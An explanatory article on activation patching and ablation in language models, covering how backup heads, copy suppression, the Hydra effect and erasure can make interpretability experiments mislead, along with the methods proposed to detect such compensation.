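# Misleading evidence from activation patching and ablation in language models, 2022–2024

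## How patching and ablation are meant to show what causes a model's behaviour

In activation patching and ablation, a researcher runs a neural network on an input, changes a few of the numbers it computes along the way, and observes the effect on the output. Ablation replaces those numbers with uninformative values, such as zeros or an average. Activation patching replaces them with the numbers that the same part of the network produced on a different input. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Around 2022, many people in that field thought these techniques provided the strongest evidence available about which parts of a language model produce which behaviour.

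Some evidence from patching and ablation was misleading. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found that important parts of a model could look unimportant when removed, that they could edit facts in places other than where patching had located them, and that a patch could change the output through a route the model does not normally use. The experiments correctly showed whether the output changed, but people drew the wrong conclusions from the results. Understanding these errors requires a rough idea of what a language model computes.

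### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a decent model gives "Paris" a high probability. The model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a fixed function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Much of the research therefore uses the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Raising the logits of all city names equally does not affect this difference.

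Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard account, in which each layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer.

The attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, then adds up vectors from those positions according to the weights. This is how information about the Eiffel Tower can reach the word "in", where the model has to predict what follows.

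An MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector h by a matrix W₁, which makes the vector much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry (researchers call these entries neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂, which brings it back to the original length:

MLP output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, and W₂ is the down-projection matrix. Because W₂ maps a long vector to a shorter one, different patterns of neuron activity can give exactly the same output.

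Attention layers and MLP layers never overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream, and after n layers it is simply

residual stream = token embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

where the token embedding is the vector the model started from, each a is the output of an attention layer and each m the output of an MLP layer. An attention layer's output is in turn the sum of its heads' outputs. At the end the model rescales the total and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get the logits. It is a convenient design for anyone who wants to divide up the credit, because the final score is a sum of separate contributions. But the contributions are not independent. Every component (a head, an attention layer, an MLP layer, or any other part that an experimenter can change by itself) takes as input the sum of what came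 before it, so a change to an early component changes the input of all the later ones.

### Removing a component

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such experiments, compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience. If damage to a region of the brain leaves an animal unable to do something, scientists assume that the region had a part in doing it. Ablation need not damage a neural network permanently, because the experimenter can replace a component's output during one run and start the next run from the intact model.

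Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a component's output is always near some other value, zero ablation gives the rest of the model a value it has never had to process. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a dataset, which they consider slightly more principled. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, so the replacement is a value the component really produces. The results are noisy, however, because they depend on which other input is chosen. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the results varied substantially between prompts, although on average the ablated layer's own contribution to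 the answer fell to about zero.

All three are imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry many facts at once: that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component that carries any of these may spoil the answer, so a spoiled answer does not show which of them the component carried.

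### Patching one run into another

Activation patching narrows the question by comparing two inputs that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the same pair of landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the output of every component. The answer is "Paris".
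2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but when the computation gets to one chosen component, the experimenter overwrites its output with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual.

If the patched run gives "Paris", or at least moves towards it, the chosen component carried something that tells the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda put a number on the movement by dividing the logit difference (LD) that the patch restored by the amount there was to restore:

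patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75, where 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. The experimenter repeats the patched run for every component of interest, such as all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, and gets a map of which components influence the output. Such a map is the usual basis for localization, the claim that the model holds or computes something in a particular part.

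Patching finds only components that respond to a difference between the two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what it can show. Heimersheim and Nanda give several options for the Colosseum sentence. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", finds those that register the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" shows where the model determines which attribute of the landmark to give.

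Patching has many variants. Causal tracing, which became famous through work on stored facts, creates its corrupted run by adding noise to the prompt's subject. Subspace patching replaces only part of an activation. Path patching sends the replaced output to only one chosen later component, while all the others receive the original. This can show whether component A affects component C directly or through component B.

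### Direct and total effect

The distinction between what a component does by itself and what it does through others comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In the textbook case, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the patient's health both directly and through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the idea to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Changing "nurse" to "man" made the figures 2.4% and 31.5%, raising the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of this increase passed through one component, they used what is now called activation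 patching, keeping the original sentence but giving only that component the value it had in the changed one.

Vig and colleagues asked about the effect of a change to the input. Later work mostly asks about the effect of a change to a component, and McGrath and colleagues supply the definitions. Let y be the answer's score, either a logit or a logit difference, and let an ablation replace a component's output c with another value c̃. Then:

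total effect = y(intact) − y(c replaced by c̃, everything downstream recomputed)

direct effect = y(intact) − y(c replaced by c̃, every other component held at its intact output)

With the subtraction in this order, a component that helps the answer has a positive effect. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so helpful components get negative numbers of the same size.

The direct effect has a useful short form. The final score is a sum of contributions, and if nothing else moves, all of them cancel in the subtraction except the component's own:

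direct effect = (c − c̃) · w / s

Here w is the vector that converts the residual stream into the answer's score, and s is the rescaling factor from the intact run. The formula holds only if s stays fixed. With zero ablation, c̃ is zero and the direct effect is what the component adds to the answer's score, which one can compute from a single ordinary run without ablation. Only outputs at the last token position can directly affect the prediction there, because outputs at earlier positions must first pass through at least one attention head.

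A toy model shows how a component's direct effect can differ from its total effect. Let the score be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". At the last position, the token embedding adds 1 to the score, head A adds 2, and a later MLP layer B adds 3, for a total of 6. B depends on A and adds nothing if A's output is missing. If the experimenter zeroes A but holds B's contribution at 3, the score falls to 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, so the direct effect of A is 2. If B is instead recomputed without A's output, the score falls to 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so the total effect of A is 5.

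The definitions do not guarantee this order, in which the total effect is at least as large as the direct effect. If B had risen from 3 to 4.5 in response to the missing output, the score after ablation would have been 5.5, and A would have had a total effect of 0.5 with its direct effect still at 2. One would still expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also break other components that relied on it. McGrath and colleagues write that they expected this.

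### Two directions, two answers

The Eiffel Tower example puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising, their term for the reverse, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests sufficiency, or whether restoring the activation is enough to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests necessity, or whether the behaviour persists without it. Zero, mean and resample ablation all test necessity.

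The difference between denoising and noising is clearest in a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Suppose a circuit has three components, where only C affects the output directly, and C is active only if A and B both are (C = A AND B). In the corrupted run, A and B are both off. Restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still off, so denoising finds only C. In the clean run, all three are on, and corrupting any one of them removes the answer, so noising finds them all.

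Now let C be active if either A or B is (C = A OR B). Restoring either A or B in the corrupted run is enough to switch C on. Corrupting only A in the clean run leaves C on, because B is still active.

| Circuit | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect | Answer lost |
| C = A OR B | Answer restored | No effect |

An experimenter who uses only ablation, and tests A and B separately, will conclude that neither does anything in the OR circuit, even though ablating both together would destroy the behaviour.

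Connections in a trained model can behave much like logic gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small by both noising and denoising, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. These labels prove little by themselves, and they come out wrong if one search returns many more connections than the other, so they also removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the damage. Removing one OR connection barely changed the output. Removing one AND connection did about as much harm as removing two, while removing a second additive connection did clearly further harm. The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function,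 as one would expect if those components back each other up.

Most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on noising, as Chen and colleagues point out, so they tend to miss components that can substitute for each other. If a search discards components as it goes, the order in which it tests them also determines which ones it reports. When either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting A first changes nothing, so the search discards A and then reports B, which has become necessary. It would have reported A if it had tested B first.

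Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a component that passes may still depend on others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising them one at a time shows that only the neuron is sufficient. The neuron still depends on the head, because its saved value comes from a clean run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". The neuron alone would fail a stricter test in Barez and colleagues' framework, which replaces everything outside the chosen components and measures how much of the behaviour is left.

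### Why researchers trusted interventions

The main alternative to patching and ablation was the probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and learns to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed it did. Vig and colleagues likewise objected that a representation may contain some information by coincidence.

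To test whether a model uses a feature that a probe can decode, researchers alter the model's activations and measure how its output changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed information about features such as parts of speech from a model's activations, then checked how much worse the model performed its normal task. How well a probe could decode a feature was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it. An earlier study that Belinkov reviews was more favourable to probes, concluding that they can identify features the model really uses, but it also relied on altering activations and observing the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) lists among the known weaknesses of probes that they find correlations, and that confirming a causal role takes a causal intervention or some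 other further test.

Neural networks are also unusually well suited to this kind of experiment. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can run the same sentence through a language model under any intervention and compare the results exactly. McGrath and colleagues add that the causal structure is known with complete certainty, down to the individual parameter, and that an experimenter can read every variable at once. These conditions help explain why the results felt like proof.

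McGrath and colleagues wrote that ablation had been suggested as "a gold standard for evidence in interpretability research", citing *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). Zhang and Nanda called patching "a standard tool for localization in language models". In *How to think about activation patching*, Nanda (2023) considered a case where patching one attention head changes the model's answer about the Colosseum's location from Rome to Paris. He wrote that this "seems like strong evidence that that head contained the key information" about the Eiffel Tower.

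Leavitt and Morcos were more guarded than the citation suggests. They criticised research that relied on attractive pictures. For example, many of the heat maps then used to explain image classifiers looked almost the same after researchers reset the network's parameters to random values. Leavitt and Morcos recommended hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and ablation was their example of an experiment that could address causes. But they also wrote that ablating a single neuron only shows the effect of disabling it in a network trained with it present, and cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place.

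### From the experiment to the claim

An intervention establishes with certainty only how much a given replacement changed the output on the inputs tested. Researchers usually want to make a claim about the model when nobody is interfering with it. They infer from "changing this part changed the output" that "the model uses this part for this purpose".

Inferring that a component causes a behaviour because replacing it changes the output is natural and often correct. But the inference assumes that the rest of the model kept working more or less normally after the replacement, and that the change reached the output by a route the model also uses on ordinary text. If either assumption fails, the output can change for reasons that have little to do with how the model produces the behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) credits causal methods with hypotheses that are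 easier to refute than those of rival methods, but it sets a high bar for a claim that could guide repairs: a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

Even if removing a part changes nothing, the model may still use that part, as the OR circuit shows. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of single-head ablations in GPT-2 small, therefore treats null results as cautiously as positive ones and calls for matched control heads and fresh data in both cases.

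Work before 2022 had already suggested that ablation results could mislead. Leavitt and Morcos describe the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a 2017 language model whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable. Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before. The neuron may never have been important, or other units may have been doing some of the same work. Leavitt and Morcos also describe experiments on neurons that respond mainly to one class of input. Ablating these neurons one at a time made them look no more useful than the rest, but ablating many together suggested that they did help a little. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this discrepancy to redundancy between units.

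## Components that take over when others are removed: backup heads and the Hydra effect

Nobody had mapped the rest of the network around the sentiment neuron, so it was hard to tell whether other units did the same work. The evidence was much clearer in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model's attention heads solve one small grammar task, then removed the three heads that write the answer. The model still gave the right answer almost as confidently as before.

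### The indirect object task

The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the repeated subject, "John". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

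A simple procedure solves the task: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether the model does something like this, the researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, taking the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are:

1. Duplicate token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on the information that the name has occurred before.
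2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the last position, where it steers the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads, at the last position, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Induction heads also help with the first step. In a text of the form "A B … A", these heads attend to B and usually predict it as the next token.

The evidence for this account was good. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), and their attention weight on the right name averaged 0.59. Wang and colleagues also passed the internal representations of names through each name mover's weight matrices. The same name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which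 Mary and John had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

### What happened without the name movers

Most types of head in the circuit had several copies. To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail.

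They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads were now writing the right name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effect, using a cut-off that they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved like weak name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured "John", and one attended to the second "John" and lowered that name's score.

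*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how the work is redistributed. It used a single sentence template and zero ablation, so its figures differ somewhat from the original ones. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the logit difference. The groups do not add up to the total because other parts of the model, such as the MLP layers, also contribute.

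| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The ablation removed 2.52 of direct contribution, and the other heads compensated for 2.28 of it. The backup name movers supplied only about half of that compensation. The rest came from heads outside the backup group, whose combined effect opposed the right answer before the ablation but not after it. The backup name movers therefore explain only part of the model's resilience.

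The result also exposed a weakness in how researchers checked circuits. The usual test was to ablate everything outside the circuit, and this one still gave 87% of the full logit difference. But if a model has two identical circuits joined by an OR, either would pass alone, and a researcher who had found one would have no reason to look for the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the model M, and F(C) that of the circuit C running alone. For any set of heads K taken from the circuit,

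incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the first of the two identical circuits, C without K has nothing left while M without K still works, so the gap is large and the omission shows.

Their own circuit, with the backups included, did well when K was a random set of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst possible K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even the circuit's 26 heads did not include everything that could contribute when other components were ablated. The MLP layers, which they left out of the analysis, showed a similar pattern. Ablating any one of them after the first did little harm, but ablating them all made the model unable to do the task.

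### Copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are among those that push against the right answer in the intact model. Like the name movers, they attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they might help the model avoid overconfident predictions.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 does much the same thing throughout ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Based on the head's weights, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token would make that same token one of the ten the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything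 the head does except attend to predicted tokens and suppress them, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

Copy suppression explains part of the IOI result with no need for a spare part. The name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the text, so the negative heads suppress it. Once the name movers are gone, there is much less of a prediction to suppress, and the negative heads stop pulling "Mary" down. To see how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before (x) and after (y) the ablation:

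share of self-repair due to a head = (y − x) / sum of (y − x) over all later heads

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. They also back each other up. If head 10.7 is ablated, the prediction it would have suppressed is still present at head 11.10, which then suppresses it more strongly.

When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backup name movers attend to it less. The negative heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and the backup heads raise it. Ablating the name movers therefore shifts the attention of both groups in favor of the correct answer.

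It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues found that most of them changed very little when only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", the obvious candidate, was removed from their input. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar puzzle in Pythia-410M, a model from another family. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch material from earlier in the text) one at a time, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. When they left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to the backup heads, the backup heads hardly responded, so some other component probably passes on the signal.

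### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar to backup heads in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". Their result suggests that the effect is not specific to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, or to the narrow IOI task.

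"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) measured each attention and MLP layer's direct effect on the model's top answer, and the total effect of ablating the layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. Contrary to expectation, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, where few later layers remain to respond to the ablation. Ranking layers by direct effect would therefore have led to quite different conclusions about which ones matter than ranking them by ablation.

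McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed far more than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

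Many late MLP layers, by contrast, had a negative direct effect in the intact model, meaning they lowered the score of the model's top answer. They lowered it less when an earlier attention layer that promoted this answer was removed. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure, which resembles copy suppression but occurs in MLP layers.

They then added up the responses of all the later layers:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect in the intact model)

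If the ablated layer had a direct effect of D and the compensation is C, the total effect is roughly D − C. The linear relationship between D and C across prompts was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This means the compensation there was predictable, but not necessarily complete. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of only about 0.6.

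Almost all of the compensation for ablating layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less, though the 92% could also be misread as another layer taking over the ablated layer's work. Other attention layers contributed considerably more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

### Self-repair and erasure in two equations

Taking over a job and ceasing to oppose it can look identical from outside. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a component x copies its input u, and a later component f sees both:

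y = x + f(x, u), where x = u in the intact model

They ask which functions f would leave the output y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to zero. Two simple ones do:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Suppose u is 3. Under erasure, the intact model computes 3 − 3 = 0. Setting x to zero also makes f zero, so the output is still 0. Under self-repair, the intact model computes 3 + 0 = 3. Setting x to zero makes f 3, so the output is still 3. The total effect of x is zero in both cases.

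The direct effect, measured with f held at its intact value, is 3 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them either. Under erasure, f stays at −3 and the output falls from 0 to −3. Under self-repair, f stays at 0 and the output falls from 3 to 0.

| u = 3 | Intact output | Total effect of x | Direct effect of x | Change in f when x is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 to 0 |
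| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 |

Only the last column and the intact output distinguish self-repair from erasure, and the two cases call for different conclusions about x. Under self-repair, x produces the whole output of the intact model, and ablation wrongly suggests that it contributes nothing. Under erasure, nothing that x writes survives to the output even in the intact model, so the ablation result of zero is an accurate measure of its net effect, and the direct effect is misleading. In real cases, erasure can be partial. With f = −0.7x, a component with a direct effect of 3 has a total effect of only 0.9, because the output is 0.9 in the intact model and 0 after the ablation. This counts as 70% compensation, even though no other component has taken over.

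Erasure also seems to be a normal part of computation in many models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text, with no ablation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid the one before it. When they scaled a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Their measure covers a layer's whole output, whereas McGrath and colleagues looked only at the score of the top answer, so the two kinds of erasure may differ.

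### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components respond to the ablated component all the time, and that ablation only reveals this response. The terms "backup" and "self-repair" instead suggest a component that is idle until something breaks.

Their main experiments had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect. Instead of simply ablating these neurons, they varied the signal in them by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true and a false statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict:

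contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal gets weaker, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. For example, with own = 0.5 and γ = −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation study would measure a repair of 1.0, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

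Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded approximately linearly to the amount of damage. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two others fairly well. A component that switched on at some level of damage would have shown a flat line followed by a jump. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

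When Gong and colleagues weakened the three name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backup heads' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This nearly proportional increase, with no sign of a threshold, supports a linear relationship.

But a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. With own = 1 and γ = −1, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 after the signal is removed, which most people would call a dormant backup. As a group, the eight backup name movers already had a small positive direct contribution in the intact model. So "release of opposition" describes the negative heads and the erasing MLP layers well, but it is doubtful for the backup name movers. The true-or-false experiments also covered only one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other tasks.

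### Dropout is not necessary

Models don't have their heads ablated in normal use, so their ability to compensate for missing ones needs an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step. A network that has to make predictions with parts missing might well develop components that can replace them.

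The model that McGrath and colleagues studied compensated for ablations even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout or related techniques that skip whole layers at random, so dropout is not a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues write that they disproved the dropout hypothesis, which is right if it was meant as a general explanation. Dropout could still strengthen the effect in models trained with it. McDougall and colleagues found only weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, but these models also differ from GPT-2 in using separate matrices for reading tokens in and for producing logits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropout.

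McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training might occasionally break a component by accident, giving an advantage to a model that could cope with this "natural dropout". Copy suppression, at least, has a more ordinary explanation. It lowers the model's error on normal text by preventing naive repetition, and the repair is a by-product. Compensation can even arise from the rescaling of the residual stream before the logits, which is not a backup component.

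### Why this misleads automated searches

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect while trying to automate ablation studies. A program that searches for circuits by ablation ranks components by their total effect, which depends on how well the rest of the model compensates for their removal.

The measurements by Gong and colleagues on the IOI task show how badly this can go wrong. From an intact logit difference of 2.57, they got these losses:

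| Heads ablated | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.30 |
| All 11 together | 1.30 |
| Sum of 11 separate ablations | 0.67 |

Suppose a search keeps only groups whose removal lowers the score by at least 0.5. It would discard the name movers, although they contribute 2.52 directly and write most of the answer. It would also discard the backups if it tested them in the intact model. If it had already removed the name movers, removing the backups would lower the score by a further 1.02, so the search would keep them as the components that produce the answer, which they do only when the name movers are missing.

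McGrath and colleagues say that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. They add that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal. They do not recommend relying on direct effects alone, because later layers may erase part of what an earlier layer writes.

Backup components also raise the question of which layer is responsible for an answer when one produces it and another would have done so in its absence. Better measurement may not settle this. Philosophers have long argued about similar cases, such as one in which an assassin kills the target but a second would have fired if the first had missed. McGrath and colleagues suggest that formal work on "actual causality", which deals with the causes of particular events, might help.

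### Searching for backups by ablating further heads

If backups are visible only after the main components are gone, one can remove the main components first and then look. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues turned this into a method that they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher has to supply a primary set, such as the three name movers. The method then works as follows:

1. Ablate each remaining head by itself in the intact model and record how the logits change.
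2. Ablate the whole primary set and record the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head in addition and record the change from the new baseline.
4. Score each head by the size of its effect in step 3 minus the size of its effect in step 1.

A backup should have a small effect at first and a larger one later. A head that never matters scores about zero, and so does a head that matters equally in both conditions. To measure the size of an effect, the method takes the changes v in the logits of all tokens and computes their variance, weighted by the probabilities p that the intact model gave those tokens:

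size = Σ p (v − v̄)², where v̄ is the weighted mean of v

The measure gives more weight to changes in the logits of likely tokens, and raising all logits equally does not affect it. Computing it does not require the right answer. The whole procedure took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single GPU.

Gong and colleagues also prove that testing single heads in the intact model is not guaranteed to find a backup, however many tests are run. Their example is a model whose signal is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not, and b is the activity of a backup. When q is 1, the signal is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, as for a disconnected component. When q is 0, the signal is b.

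They tested the method on the IOI circuit, where they could compare the ranking with the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The table reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.60 |
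| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.94 |
| Growth in the gradient-based estimate | 0.94 |
| Growth in direct contribution to the right name | 0.97 |

Comparing the two conditions helps, and the choice of measure matters little. The measure in the last row has an advantage because Wang and colleagues originally used nearly the same quantity to identify the backups.

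The AUC of 0.94 also makes the method's ranking sound more accurate than it was. Only eight of the 141 candidates counted as backups, and the method placed four of them in its top eight and about six in its top 20. The other four candidates in the top eight may not be mistakes, since the original cut-off for backups was arbitrary.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed. To test whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to produce the same ranking, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

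They also tested whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair. After ablating the name movers, they froze the method's top eight heads at their intact outputs so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight documented backups were frozen and 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. This shows that the selected heads' response matters. The test is not a good way to compare methods, however, because freezing heads chosen by a gradient-based method that found none of the documented backups caused an even larger drop of 1.36.

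The results are weaker beyond the name movers. Gong and colleagues used four primary sets in turn (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), each with three prompt formats. For every remaining head, they measured how much of the repair was lost when they froze it, and compared this loss with the method's score on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For duplicate token heads it was 0.03. Outside the circuit the method was tested on most, its scores tend to rise with the measured loss, but too weakly to predict much about any particular head.

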